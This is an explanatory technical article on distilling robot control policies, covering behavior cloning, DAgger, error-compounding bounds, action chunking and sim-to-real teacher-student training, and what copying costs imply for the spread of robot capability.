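# Distillation of robot control policies and what it means for the spread of robot capability

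## What is a robot control policy, and what does it mean to distill one?

A robot control policy is a function, today usually a neural network, that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. To distill a policy is to train a new one, the student, to reproduce the behavior of an existing one, the teacher. Engineers mostly do this for practical reasons, such as a teacher that is too large for the robot's onboard computer. But people can also use distillation to get a working policy without paying to develop the teacher, so the cost of distillation affects who will have capable robots and how soon.

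### An arm and a cup

At each step, a robot control policy receives an observation and returns an action. For an arm instructed to pick up a cup, the observation is typically camera images plus the positions of the arm's joints, and the action is typically a target for each joint and for the gripper. In *UniLAP* (2026), the observation for a cup-stacking arm is a single color image, seven joint angles and how far the gripper is open. An arm's control frequency is the number of actions it carries out per second.

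Robot policies usually predict several actions at once. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) defines an action chunk as the next *k* actions, predicted together from one observation, and reports that virtually all state-of-the-art robot policies use chunks. The cup-stacking arm executes a chunk of 16 actions at about 4.5 per second before requesting another, so roughly three and a half seconds pass between observations. If somebody moves the cup in that time, the gripper still closes where the cup used to be. The policies in *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (2026) update sooner, predicting one second of motion at 30 actions per second and executing half of it before predicting again.

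All of these numbers are specific to one embodiment, meaning a particular robot body with its joints, motors, hands and cameras. A policy that outputs seven joint angles has one output too many for an arm with six joints. It can run on a seven-jointed arm with longer links, but the same angles put the gripper in a different place.

### The layers of a robot's software

The policy that reaches for the cup usually sits between two other programs. Above it, a planner breaks a request such as "clear the table" into steps such as "pick up the cup". Below it, a motor controller converts joint targets into torques, which it has to do quickly. The control interface for a Franka Robotics arm common in research laboratories accepts commands and returns measurements 1,000 times a second, according to the company's *Franka Control Interface Overview*.

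In many current systems the middle layer is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. A VLA is a large policy built on a model pretrained on images and text. Google develops the upper two layers as separate models. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents a model for video understanding, tool orchestration and collaboration between robots, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduces the company's most capable VLA.

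Two systems show how much of such a stack is now learned. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes Physical Intelligence's system of the same name, and Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* presents the software of the company's humanoid robot.

| Layer | π0.7 | Helix 02 |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Learned; writes the next subtask as text (a person can also supply it) | Learned; passes goals down as internal representations |
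| Images and instruction to actions | Learned; a VLA with about 5 billion parameters, 50 actions per second on most robots | Learned; joint targets 200 times a second |
| Motor control | A simple fixed formula | Learned; a network with 10 million parameters, 1,000 commands per second |

The upper layers are learned in both systems, and only the bottom layer differs. Figure trained its bottom layer in simulation to replace hand-written code, which it says was 109,504 lines of C++. The announcement includes no measured comparison with that code.

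The fixed formula matters more for copying than its simplicity suggests. In its standard form the controller computes, for each joint,

torque = stiffness × (target angle − actual angle) + damping × (target speed − actual speed) + a correction for gravity.

Engineers choose the stiffness and the damping, which they call gains. Suppose a joint at rest has to press with 2 newton-metres of torque. The policy must set a target 0.02 radians beyond the joint's actual position if the stiffness is 100 newton-metres per radian, or 0.2 radians beyond it if the stiffness is 10. *Tune to Learn* (Bronars, Park and Agrawal, 2026) used this relation to rewrite simulated demonstrations for many gain settings, changing the recorded actions while keeping the arm's motion almost identical. It also examined several large public robot datasets and found that they rarely include exact gains. Someone who obtains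 a policy's actions without the controller settings must therefore partly guess what those actions mean physically.

### From behavior cloning to distillation

The plainest way to get a policy from examples is behavior cloning. A person steers the arm by remote control through picking up the cup, perhaps a hundred times, while a computer records each observation *o* and the action *a* that went with it. Training then adjusts the policy π to minimize

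L = − Σ log π(aₜ | oₜ),

where the sum runs over all recorded pairs. The loss is low when the policy gives high probability to what the person actually did. For a policy with action chunks, the next *k* recorded actions take the place of aₜ. For a policy that outputs a single best guess, engineers commonly use the squared difference between the guess and the recorded action, which amounts to the same loss if one assumes normally distributed errors of constant size.

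A policy that makes a single guess can fit human data poorly, since people grasp a cup sometimes by the rim and sometimes by the handle, and the average of the two grasps may miss both. This is one reason diffusion and flow-matching policies now dominate. Both turn random noise into an action chunk over several steps. A diffusion policy does this by removing the noise, while a flow-matching policy learns a velocity that carries the noise to an action chunk. It is less clear how much variety in actions matters in practice, since Lazzati and colleagues saw little of it in the diffusion policies they trained.

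Policy distillation uses the same method, with a trained network in place of the person. The term goes back to *Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2015), a Google DeepMind paper on Atari video games that used no robots. Researchers had already distilled image classifiers, whose outputs are probabilities. The Atari teachers instead output an estimate of the future score for each available joystick move. Rusu and colleagues tried three ways of training a student on those estimates. The student could learn only the teacher's top-rated move, reproduce all the estimates under a squared-error loss, or learn a probability distribution computed from the estimates, with most of the weight on the best moves. The loss for the third is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another.

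On the game Breakout, a student trained to match its teacher's distribution over moves reached 95 percent of the teacher's score. A student trained only on the teacher's top move reached 78 percent, and one trained to copy its raw estimates of expected score reached 34 percent. The raw estimates did badly because two moves often differ very slightly in expected score, and a squared-error loss gives such small differences almost no weight, even when the choice of move depends on them. The student's performance therefore depends on which of the teacher's outputs it learns from, as well as on how many examples it gets.

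Joint targets are continuous numbers rather than choices from a short list of moves, so robot students often learn to match the teacher's targets directly. Choi, Kim and Han (2026), in *SymVD*, did this in simulation with a 7-billion-parameter VLA as the teacher and a small student that also learned from rewards. With plain squared-error matching, the student leveled off without surpassing its teacher and made no meaningful progress on a drawer-opening task where the teacher was weak.

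Behavior cloning and distillation overlap, since cloning a policy's recorded actions is one way to distill it. But a teacher network can also supply actions for situations that were never recorded. This helps with compounding error, in which small mistakes carry the student into unfamiliar states where it makes larger ones. The standard remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, in which the student acts and the teacher provides the action it would take in each state the student reaches.

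### Why people distill policies

Much of the robotics literature is about making policies smaller and faster. *Offline Semantic Guidance for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Policy Distillation* (2026) lists several methods for making VLAs small or fast enough for the modest computers that robots carry. The early Atari results were encouraging, with students that had 25, 7 and 4 percent of the teacher's parameters averaging 108, 102 and 84 percent of its score. Small networks that learned the games by trial and error did considerably worse. Rusu and colleagues suggested that a network needs much more capacity to discover good play than to represent it afterwards. If this holds for robots too, someone copying a policy can use a smaller network than the original developer needed.

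A second purpose of distillation is to replace inputs that a real robot lacks. A teacher trained in simulation can be given the exact position of a cup, an example of what roboticists call privileged information, and it learns more easily than one that must find the cup in an image. *Humanoid Horizon* (2026) trained a teacher this way to control a simulated humanoid carrying objects around a room, then distilled it into students that received only camera or depth images and a plain-language instruction such as "carry the laptop to the desk".

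Distillation can also merge specialist policies into one. Rusu and colleagues combined ten single-game teachers into one network, which kept 89 percent of their scores on average, ranging from 32 percent on Space Invaders to 155 percent on Seaquest. A network trained directly on all ten games had failed on most of them. *Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Flow-Based Vision-Language-Action Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also merges specialists, in this case VLA policies for robot manipulation.

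Finally, a group may distill a policy to acquire a capability that someone else built. Lu, Liu and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong (*TILDE*, 2026) started from π0.5, an earlier VLA by Physical Intelligence, because pretraining on large collections of robot data is too expensive for many laboratories. Without that pretraining, their student policies learned from the teacher to fold a dishcloth, put pens in a cup and pack drinks into a box.

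Only this last purpose is itself proliferation, meaning the spread of a capability to people who could not have built it, or not so soon. The others can still make proliferation easier. A smaller policy runs on cheaper hardware, a policy that needs only a camera runs on robots without special sensors, and a merged policy lets someone copy one teacher instead of ten. The training procedure may be identical in all these cases, so it is hard to tell a distiller's purpose from the method alone.

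### Levels of access to a teacher

How well someone can copy a policy depends on how much access they have to it. Having the weights, the network's trained parameters, gives the most access, because the copier can then run the teacher anywhere, retrain it and read its internal states. The student in *Think Like a World Model, Act Like a VLA* (2026) learns its actions from recorded demonstrations and everything else from the teacher's internal states, so the method does not need the teacher's actions. The method of Ni and colleagues also needs internal access, because it queries each specialist at the intermediate steps between noise and finished action, which an observer can't see by watching the robot move.

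A copier with less access can still put the teacher in situations they choose and record what it does. A company would grant this kind of access if it sold use of a policy over a network but kept the weights. This is enough for the training loss used by Lu and colleagues, because the student receives the teacher's action chunks and nothing from inside the network, which is also why the two can have different architectures. However, Lu and colleagues first fine-tuned the teacher on demonstrations of each task with their own arm, which a customer with only query access could not do unless the owner offered fine-tuning as a service.

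Logs are a weaker form of access because they record observations and actions from situations that somebody else chose, but a model can still learn a great deal from them. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 partly on episodes recorded from earlier specialist policies, which had used reinforcement learning (trial and reward) to learn single tasks such as making espresso. The general model matched those specialists, and a version trained without any recordings of policies at work did worse on every task tested. Physical Intelligence had advantages that an outsider would lack, since it owned the robots, knew the controllers and could have people grade the episodes for quality and mistakes.

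Video alone is the least informative source for copying a policy. A film of an arm lifting a cup shows where the gripper went but not the joint targets, the forces or the controller's gains, so the copier has to infer the actions. Developers do train robot models on video, but mostly of people. *Robotics will not have a clean Llama moment* (Jayaraj, 2026) cites NVIDIA's statement that it pretrained one of its robot models on more than 20,000 hours of first-person human footage. Such footage can help a model that also learns from robot data, but that is weak evidence that anyone could reconstruct a particular policy by filming the robot.

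### Three measures of "cheap"

Whether copying is cheap depends on what one counts, and three quantities are worth keeping apart.

Copying a policy can take less data and robot time than building one, though how much less depends on the teacher. Each Atari student trained on 500 hours of its teacher's play, less than half of what the teacher's own training had taken, which is a modest saving. The saving looks much larger when the teacher is a large pretrained model. Lu and colleagues let the student attempt each task, had another model detect when it was stuck, and then let the teacher take over. A usable episode of putting pens in the cup took 31 seconds on average, so the 90 episodes in their largest run amount to about 46 minutes of robot time, on top of 100 human demonstrations and the computing. One of their student models also exists in a version pretrained on more than 200,000 robot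 episodes, and the distilled version without that pretraining beat it on all three tasks.

Another is how much of the teacher's performance the student keeps. With those 90 extra episodes, a student with the same design as the teacher scored 86.1 on the pens, where the teacher scored 87.0, and 77.8 on the dishcloth, where the teacher scored 87.5. A student with a different design and about a quarter of the parameters scored 77.8 on the pens but only 40.3 on the dishcloth. These scores give credit for partly completed tasks and come from 27 trials for the pens and 12 for the dishcloth. That is too few for a gap of a point or two to be meaningful, but the second student's 47-point gap on the dishcloth is clearly large enough.

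The remaining quantity is the work that the copier must repeat for each new robot or setting. Jayaraj, an engineer at an agricultural robotics company, argues that this work distinguishes robots from language models. A team that downloads a policy still has to tune it on data from its own robot and validate it on the machine that will do the work, and later the cameras shift, the tools wear and the fixtures move. His article is an opinion piece based on experience and doesn't measure how much work this takes. But the experiments in Hong Kong show the same pattern on a small scale. All three tasks used the same type of arm and the same pretrained teacher, but each still needed its own demonstrations from human operators: 100 for the pens, 100 for the drinks and 200 for the dishcloth.

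## Why is copying actions harder than copying text?

A robot's mistakes change what it sees next, and a student trained on recordings has learned only from situations its teacher got into. Language models have this problem too, since each word depends on the words before it. But words come from a fixed list, so a student can reproduce its teacher's choice exactly, whereas a joint angle is a continuous number that the student can only approximate. In the worst case, a tiny difference grows exponentially with the number of steps.

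### How small errors compound

Suppose a student learned to pick up a cup by behavior cloning and chooses a wrong action once in 10,000 steps in the situations its teacher recorded. On one attempt, it moves the gripper slightly too far and knocks the cup over. The teacher never knocked the cup over, so no recording shows a cup lying on its side. The error rate of one in 10,000 no longer applies, and the student may choose wrongly at every remaining step.

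Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the task's length. Let ε be the probability of a wrong action per step in the teacher's situations, let T be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. The chance that the student goes wrong at some point is at most εT, and going wrong can spoil at most T steps, so

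extra cost compared with the teacher ≤ εT × T = εT².

An arm that acts 20 times a second takes 500 steps in 25 seconds. With ε = 0.0001, the bound is 0.0001 × 500² = 25. Up to 5 percent of attempts go wrong, and each of those may waste up to 500 steps, so the average is at most 25 wasted steps per attempt. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the bound.

Adding more recordings of the same kind may not help. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) trained a student to steer a kart in a video game by copying a person's laps on a track with no barriers at the edge. The student kept falling off however many laps they added, because the laps were all much alike and didn't show how to recover. They saw the same problem in a Super Mario game. The teacher always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so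 the recordings didn't show what to do when pressed against one, and the student often got stuck there.

### The DAgger algorithm

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works as follows:

1. Record the teacher doing the task, and train a first student on the recordings.
2. Let the student act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have the teacher give the action it would have taken in each of those situations.
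4. Add these pairs to all the earlier data and train a new student on the whole set.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the student that does best in validation.

In early rounds, the teacher can also control some of the steps, because a poor first student may spend its time in situations that a better one would never reach.

The bound for DAgger is uTε plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate in the situations that the students reach, and u is the largest number of steps that one wrong action can lose if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher can always recover with the loss of one step, u = 1 and the main term for the 25-second task is 500 × 0.0001 = 0.05, instead of 25. If a mistake is irreversible, such as dropping a glass, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. The comparison slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because its student has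 to reach the same ε over a wider range of situations.

In theory, DAgger may need a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, which would be hundreds for this task. But with one lap of about 1,000 images per round, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after fifteen. The main difficulty is that the teacher has to be available throughout. This is easy when the teacher is a network in a simulator, where engineers often use DAgger to train humanoid robots.

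### When the number of steps stops mattering

For years the T² bound looked like the price of learning from recordings alone. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that it often isn't. They analyzed behavior cloning with its usual loss on log probabilities, the log loss, which is also the standard loss for training language models. For a teacher that always takes the same action in the same situation, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ

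extra cost ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where n is the number of recorded episodes, R is the largest total reward an episode can bring, and |Π| is the number of different policies the student could turn out to be. T does not appear. If an episode earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, a longer task needs no more demonstrations than a short one, as long as the set of candidate policies stays the same size.

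The proof compares whole episodes instead of single steps. If the student and the teacher start in the same state, they face the same situations until they first choose different actions. The probability that they disagree somewhere in an episode is therefore the same whichever one is in control, so recordings of the teacher show how often the student will diverge on its own. Each episode in which it diverges loses at most R, and training with the log loss keeps the proportion of such episodes on the order of 1/n, however long they are.

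This result holds only if the student can represent the teacher exactly and uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. If reward accumulates at every step, R grows with T, and so does the bound. If the teacher also acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with T². The first condition matters most for distillation because engineers often choose a student much smaller than its teacher. Under one common measure of how badly the student's network fits, the resulting loss in performance is again multiplied by T.

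The argument fails for continuous actions because it requires the student to match the teacher exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) considers a teacher whose action depends on a single number between 0 and 1 and never changes too steeply. From n perfect examples, a student can learn the action to within about 1/n, yet the probability that its action differs from the teacher's at a new point can still be 1. For example, the student might send a joint to 0.7312 radians when the teacher sends it to 0.7310. They disagree from the first step of every episode, so a bound based on how often they disagree is useless. Rounding the angles to a grid makes exact matches possible, but it introduces an error that can grow.

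### Exponential growth with continuous actions

Simchowitz and colleagues then proved that the error can grow much faster than T². They did so for systems that look easy to control. In their sense a system is stable if the effect of any small push shrinks by a constant factor at every step, and they required this both when the system runs by itself and when the teacher controls it. They constructed tasks of this kind in which the student's error is at least

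C × min(1.05ᵀ × εₙ, cap).

Here εₙ is the error that a good student can reach after n demonstrations in the situations the teacher encounters, and C is a constant. The cap depends on how abruptly the student's actions may change between states. The result holds for every training method that uses only the recordings, including offline reinforcement learning, which learns from logged data and rewards. It applies to "simple" students, which have no memory, whose average action varies smoothly with the state, and whose actions have the same randomness, if any, in every state.

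The proof uses two systems that produce identical demonstrations but need different corrections. Let x be the robot's sideways deviation from the path in the demonstrations. The teacher stays on the path, so x is zero throughout the relevant recordings. For one choice of the numbers in the construction, a student that copies the teacher's behavior along the path produces

- in system 1, next x = (1.2 + *a*) × x
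- in system 2, next x = (−0.95 + *a*) × x

where *a* is the student's own reaction to a deviation. The deviation shrinks only if the number in brackets lies between −1 and 1. In system 1 that requires *a* to be between −2.2 and −0.2, and in system 2 it requires *a* to be between −0.05 and 1.95. These ranges don't overlap. The best compromise is *a* = −0.125, with which the deviation grows by 7.5 percent a step in both systems. The two teachers would use −1.2 and 0.95, which remove a deviation at once, but the recordings never show them doing so.

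System 1 is stable by itself, because movement along the path pulls a sideways deviation back. It seems unstable here because the teacher's action happens to cancel this pull. This is harmless for the teacher, which has its own correction, but the student copies the action without the correction. A student that did nothing would be safe, though it would fail to imitate the teacher. The first small deviation comes from another part of the task, where the teacher's actions follow a curve that the student can learn only approximately.

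An error that grows exponentially, even slowly, becomes large over a whole task. If it grows 2 percent per step, it is about 20,000 times as large after 500 steps (1.02⁵⁰⁰), so an error of a hundredth of a millimetre would become 20 centimetres.

If the system may be unstable without control, the lower bound becomes 2ᵀ × εₙ, up to a cap. This bound applies to any student that learns only from ordinary demonstrations, even one with memory and arbitrary randomness. However, the proof requires a complicated system, which for 500 steps works out to one whose state is described by at least 56 numbers.

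### Growth rates in simulated robots

Both lower bounds are worst-case results, so they show only that some tasks behave this way. The 1.05 comes from the construction, not from a measurement on any robot. Both bounds also assume that the student's developer doesn't know the system's dynamics. A developer who did could consider only students that keep the system stable, although finding one might take a lot of computation.

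In practice, a student copying continuous actions doesn't always fall visibly further behind its teacher as episodes get longer. Foster and colleagues trained students to control a simulated two-legged walker with six continuous actions, and the students' shortfall stayed about the same in longer episodes. Each student had the same architecture as its teacher, and the task was simply to keep walking, so longer episodes required no new skills.

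Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, measured error growth directly in twelve simulated manipulation tasks. Goyal added an error to one action, about as large as a trained policy typically makes, then replayed the remaining actions unchanged and tracked the gap from the undisturbed run for up to 24 steps. On four tasks with human demonstrations, the median growth per step was about 0.9 percent for picking up a can, 1.5 percent for lifting a block, 1.7 percent for fitting a square nut and roughly 2 percent for hanging a tool. A rate of 2 percent is therefore realistic over a short period, and it makes an error about 1.6 times as large in 24 steps.

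Extending these rates to 500 steps would be wrong, because Goyal found that most of the growth comes early. In most of the tested states, the change was too small or too uncertain to classify. Among the rest, growth was more common than shrinkage. Letting the policy take a new observation and choose new actions at every step rarely turned growth into clear shrinkage, as one would expect of a student policy trained without examples of recovery.

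### Ways to limit the growth

The theorems have conditions, and each common remedy in robot learning works by removing one of them.

Action chunking, in which the student executes several actions before looking again, is the most widespread remedy for compounding errors. The student can't amplify its latest error by reacting badly to it during a chunk, and if the system is stable by itself, the error shrinks before the student next looks. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that long enough chunks keep the total error within a constant factor of the training error, however many steps the task takes, if the system is stable by itself and the student would also be stable on the dynamics implicit in its own predictions. The chunks can be fairly short. A robot arm may meet the first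 condition because its motor controller continually pulls it towards the latest target position. Without such stability, chunking can do harm. It ruined performance on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose joints the policy drives directly.

Stability is a less certain explanation for why chunking works on real tasks. Zhang and colleagues found a large benefit on the tool-hanging task, which came from executing more actions between observations. Predicting more actions without executing more had little lasting effect. But on the same task, Goyal measured errors growing by about 2 percent a step, while the stability explanation requires them to shrink. Both findings could be right if errors shrink later in a chunk or in the directions that matter for the task, but nobody has shown this.

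Lazzati and colleagues explain the benefit of chunking differently. On 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, they had policies choose a new action at every step, but from an observation several steps old. These delayed policies did as well as chunking or better, so committing to a whole sequence wasn't necessary. A delayed policy also reacts less to its latest errors, which fits part of the stability explanation. On other tasks delay alone wasn't enough, and they attribute the remaining benefit to averaging. A chunked policy learns to predict the same action from many earlier observations, so it behaves somewhat like a group of models whose errors partly cancel.

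Whatever the explanation, chunking seems to compensate for a weakness of imitation. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) points out that in reinforcement learning and in model predictive control, where a program plans ahead with a model of the system, the best policies update as fast as they can. Policies trained by imitation, however, do better when they observe less often, although they then react late when somebody moves the cup.

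The condition that randomness be the same in every state doesn't apply to diffusion policies. In the example with two systems, a student could choose at random between the two teachers' corrections, *a* = −1.2 and *a* = 0.95, which would give it an even chance at each step of removing the deviation permanently. The chance that any deviation remains after ten steps is about one in a thousand, although it would then be some 2,100 times as large. A diffusion policy can in principle choose this way, but a smooth policy with constant noise can't. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated their difficult system, a diffusion policy accumulated less error than plain behavior cloning, and chunks of four or eight actions reduced the error further. Random commands still did better than every trained policy, which gives an idea of how unusual the system is. Randomness may matter less in practice, since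 the diffusion policies that Lazzati and colleagues trained showed little of it.

Another remedy is to change the demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the teacher's action before the robot executes it, but record the action the teacher intended. The noise pushes the robot off its path, so the recordings show how the teacher recovers. They proved that when half the episodes are noisy and half are clean, the error grows at most in proportion to T, even in systems that are unstable without control. The proof requires that the teacher can recover from small pushes and that both the dynamics and the policies are smooth. On simulated running and humanoid tasks, this single round of data collection did about as well as DAgger. Recording the noisy actions instead of the intended ones led to very poor performance.

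Simchowitz and colleagues proved that, even without added noise, plain behavior cloning avoids exponential error growth if the teacher's states are spread smoothly in every direction around its usual path. A policy doing a routine job well is unlikely to produce such data. A copier can add variation by disturbing the teacher on purpose, but this requires being able to run the teacher, not just having logs of its normal operation.

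The last remedy is further contact with the teacher or the robot, which the assumptions behind the lower bounds exclude. Examples include DAgger, on-policy distillation of VLAs, and the teacher's takeovers in the experiments of Lu and colleagues.

### Language agents also take many steps

One objection is that this contrast between text and motion is out of date. Language-model agents now work through long sequences of actions, and developers also distill language models on-policy, which they would seem to have little reason to do if errors did not compound in text.

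The objection is right that discrete actions offer no general protection. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Matti Kääriäinen in which a student predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. With ε = 0.0001 and 500 items, the formula gives about 12 expected mistakes, compared with 0.05 if errors were independent. Foster and colleagues also found that the students' shortfall grew with sequence length in a task resembling text, in which a model had to close a series of open brackets in the right order. They attribute this to the teacher, which needed a more complex network for longer sequences and was therefore harder to copy.

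On-policy training can also help for reasons unrelated to task length. Foster and colleagues constructed a two-step task in which the teacher's first action is very hard to imitate, but any mistake is easy to correct in the second step. A student that learns from recordings needs very many of them to get the first step right, while one trained with DAgger needs only a few episodes to learn the correction. A small language model that can't reproduce everything a large one does may benefit similarly, even on short tasks.

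Copying actions is harder than copying text because the student's errors can get worse and are harder to avoid. An agent that types the same command as its teacher leaves the computer in the same state, so its next step starts with no accumulated error. A robot never returns to exactly the teacher's state, so it must correct its deviations, and good demonstrations tend to leave those corrections out. Transcripts of a language model's ordinary work can therefore be enough to train a strong student, whereas someone copying a robot policy will more often need to run the teacher, disturb it, or query it for the action it would take in states the student reached by mistake.

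## How does a teacher trained in simulation become a policy for a real robot?

Engineers first train a teacher in a simulator by reinforcement learning with privileged information. They then distill it into a student that receives only what the robot's own cameras and joint sensors measure, and run the student on the robot. This method relies on the teacher always being available in the simulator to correct the student.

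### Learning by cheating

A policy that learns from images by trial and reward has to learn where the cup is and how to grasp it at the same time, and a failed grasp doesn't show which of the two went wrong. Teacher-student training separates these tasks. The teacher only has to learn the grasp, and the student then learns to find the cup in images, with the teacher's action as the correct answer at every step.

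The method comes from research on self-driving cars. In *Learning by Cheating* (2019), Chen, Zhou and colleagues trained a simulated driver that received the street layout and the position of everyone else on the road, then used this teacher to train a student that had only images. The student was the first to complete every task in the original benchmark of the CARLA driving simulator. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020), Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues applied the method to ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Their teacher had the exact shape of the ground and its contact with the feet, while the student had no camera and had to infer both from the recent motion of its joints and body. Reinforcement learning without a teacher had failed to produce such a blind policy in a reasonable time. The student walked through mud, snow and running water, although it had trained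 only on rigid ground in simulation. In 2022, Takahiro Miki and colleagues extended the approach to four-legged robots that also sense the terrain ahead.

Walking needs little vision, and a simulator can model hard ground fairly well. Picking things up by camera is more difficult on both counts.

### Training the teacher

*VIRAL* (Xue, Ben and colleagues, 2025) applied the recipe to a Unitree G1 humanoid that walks between two tables. At each table, the robot puts down the object it is holding, picks up another and turns around. The team came from NVIDIA and several universities.

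At every step the teacher receives 226 numbers, including the position of each object relative to the hand, the forces on the fingertips and the current stage of the task. It outputs changes to the walking speed and to the arm and finger targets. A separate controller, trained earlier, drives the motors to carry out these changes and keeps the robot balanced.

The reward is a sum of about three dozen terms that the engineers wrote and weighted by hand. One of them, for approaching the next object, is

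reward = exp(−4 × (d − 0.45)²),

where d is the distance in metres between robot and object, so the reward peaks at 45 centimetres. Other terms penalize tilting the object, moving jerkily or falling over.

Even with all this help, a policy that starts from random movements almost never gets as far as the second object. Xue and colleagues therefore recorded people steering the simulated robot through the task 200 times and started training episodes from moments in those recordings. This let the teacher practise the late stages from the start of training, though it never copied the recorded actions. It succeeded in nearly 95 percent of attempts with these starting points and in below 10 percent without them.

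Computing power mattered almost as much. The full run used 16 GPUs (graphics processors) to simulate 32,768 copies of the scene in parallel. With one or two GPUs, the teacher's success rate leveled off far below a useful level, so longer training would probably not have been enough. With 8 to 16 GPUs, its success rate consistently passed 90 percent.

### Distilling the teacher into a camera policy

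The student receives one 192-by-108-pixel color image and 113 numbers, mostly joint positions, joint speeds and recent commands. It does not receive object positions, contact forces or the positions of its own fingers. In simulation, the teacher receives the privileged state while the student receives the image, and training minimizes the squared difference between their actions.

The states the student trains on depend on which policy controls the simulated robot. The teacher acts in a fraction α of the simulated scenes, as in behavior cloning, and the student acts in the rest, as in DAgger. Xue and colleagues compared several values of α. With α = 1, which is pure cloning, the training error fell fastest, but the resulting policy couldn't correct its own mistakes and did badly both in a second simulator and on the real robot. This was compounding error again, and the usual remedy of letting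 the student act during training worked. With α = 0.5, the student learned slightly more slowly but did much better in deployment, so they used that value.

The student phase ran on 64 GPUs because rendering images makes simulation at least ten times slower. With fewer GPUs, the student learned more slowly and less steadily and ended with a slightly lower success rate, but outright failures occurred only in teacher training.

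Training can take fewer than 64 GPUs. In *Counterfactual Video Generation Enables Scalable Humanoid Loco-Manipulation*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used 8 GPUs of the same model in each phase to train the same type of robot to pick up, carry and drop objects. Their student received depth images, which record distances rather than the colors and textures that a color-camera policy has to learn to ignore.

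### Domain randomization and calibration

A student trained in one simulated room may rely on details that no real room shares. Domain randomization varies those details during training so that a real room looks like one more variation. In VIRAL, the lighting and the materials of the floor, table and objects differed from scene to scene. The engineers also shifted the camera by up to 5 centimetres, rotated it by up to 6 degrees, blurred some images and delayed others. A student trained without any of these variations lost 35 percent of its success rate when tested in varied simulated scenes.

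The clearest measurements of how much visual variety a policy needs in training come from *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (Xue, He and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes DoorMan, a policy that lets a G1 humanoid open doors using a color camera. The team varied the doors' size, weight, hinges and latches, then tested different amounts of variety in appearance. In 120 trials per setting on simulated doors that open towards the robot, a policy trained on uniformly gray scenes succeeded 5 percent of the time. Random plain colors and varied lighting raised this to 66 percent. With varied lighting and a tenth of the available surface textures, success reached 78 percent, and the full set of textures raised it to 81 percent. With the full set but fixed lighting, it fell to 56 percent. A moderate amount of variety therefore gave most of the benefit,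 as long as the lighting varied too.

Engineers randomize the values they don't know and use calibration to narrow that uncertainty. The fingers of the G1's hand have high gear ratios, and the simulated fingers initially moved quite differently from the real ones. The VIRAL team had the real hand close and open, replayed the same commands in simulation, and adjusted the simulated stiffness, damping and inertia until the two movements matched. They also aligned the simulated camera with the real one by comparing their views. The camera's mounting differs from one G1 to the next and can drift over time, so calibration is a recurring job for anyone who wants the skill on another robot.

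A group can also train the student without rendered images. In *ReDOA* (2026), the teacher trained in simulation runs on the real robot, and the student learns from the images recorded there. But the teacher still needs the object's position as an input, so the group has to measure it in the laboratory.

### Fifty-nine trials on a real humanoid

The VIRAL student controlled the real robot without further training and completed 54 of 59 consecutive cycles. It ran on a desktop workstation with a high-end graphics card, not on the robot.

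For comparison, two people steered the same robot through the same task. An expert with more than 1,000 hours of practice succeeded every time and took 21.4 seconds per cycle, compared with 20.2 for the policy. A novice with about an hour of practice succeeded 73 percent of the time and was much slower. Both people and the policy sent commands to the same balancing controller, so the comparison is reasonably fair, though it covers only one task and one person at each skill level.

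Wang and colleagues' policy did about as well, succeeding in 55 of 60 real trials with new boxes, bins, barrels and balls, and in 32 of 40 with other objects, such as chairs and backpacks. It had more help, because a person used a joystick to direct where the robot walked and when it let go.

### The realizability gap

Suppose the cup is behind a cereal box, sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right. The teacher has the cup's coordinates and reaches straight for it, but the student's image shows only the box. The student can't learn to copy the teacher here, however long it trains, because the same image is paired with two different actions. The part of the teacher's behavior that depends on information the student lacks is the realizability gap.

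*Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (2026), which is about choosing which measurements to take rather than about robots, gives the ceiling for discrete actions:

best possible agreement = average over observations o of [ maxₐ P(teacher chooses a | o) ].

If the cup is on the left 60 percent of the time, a student that sees only the box can agree with the teacher at most 60 percent of the time, whatever its size or architecture. The result can be worse with continuous actions and a squared-error loss. If the teacher moves 10 centimetres left in 60 percent of cases and 10 centimetres right in the others, the student with the lowest error moves 2 centimetres left and hits the box. DAgger doesn't help, because its guarantee depends on the error rate in the situations the student reaches, and the missing information limits how low that rate can go.

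A sensible robot would lean over to look behind the box. The teacher already has that information, so it never leans over and never labels leaning as the right action.

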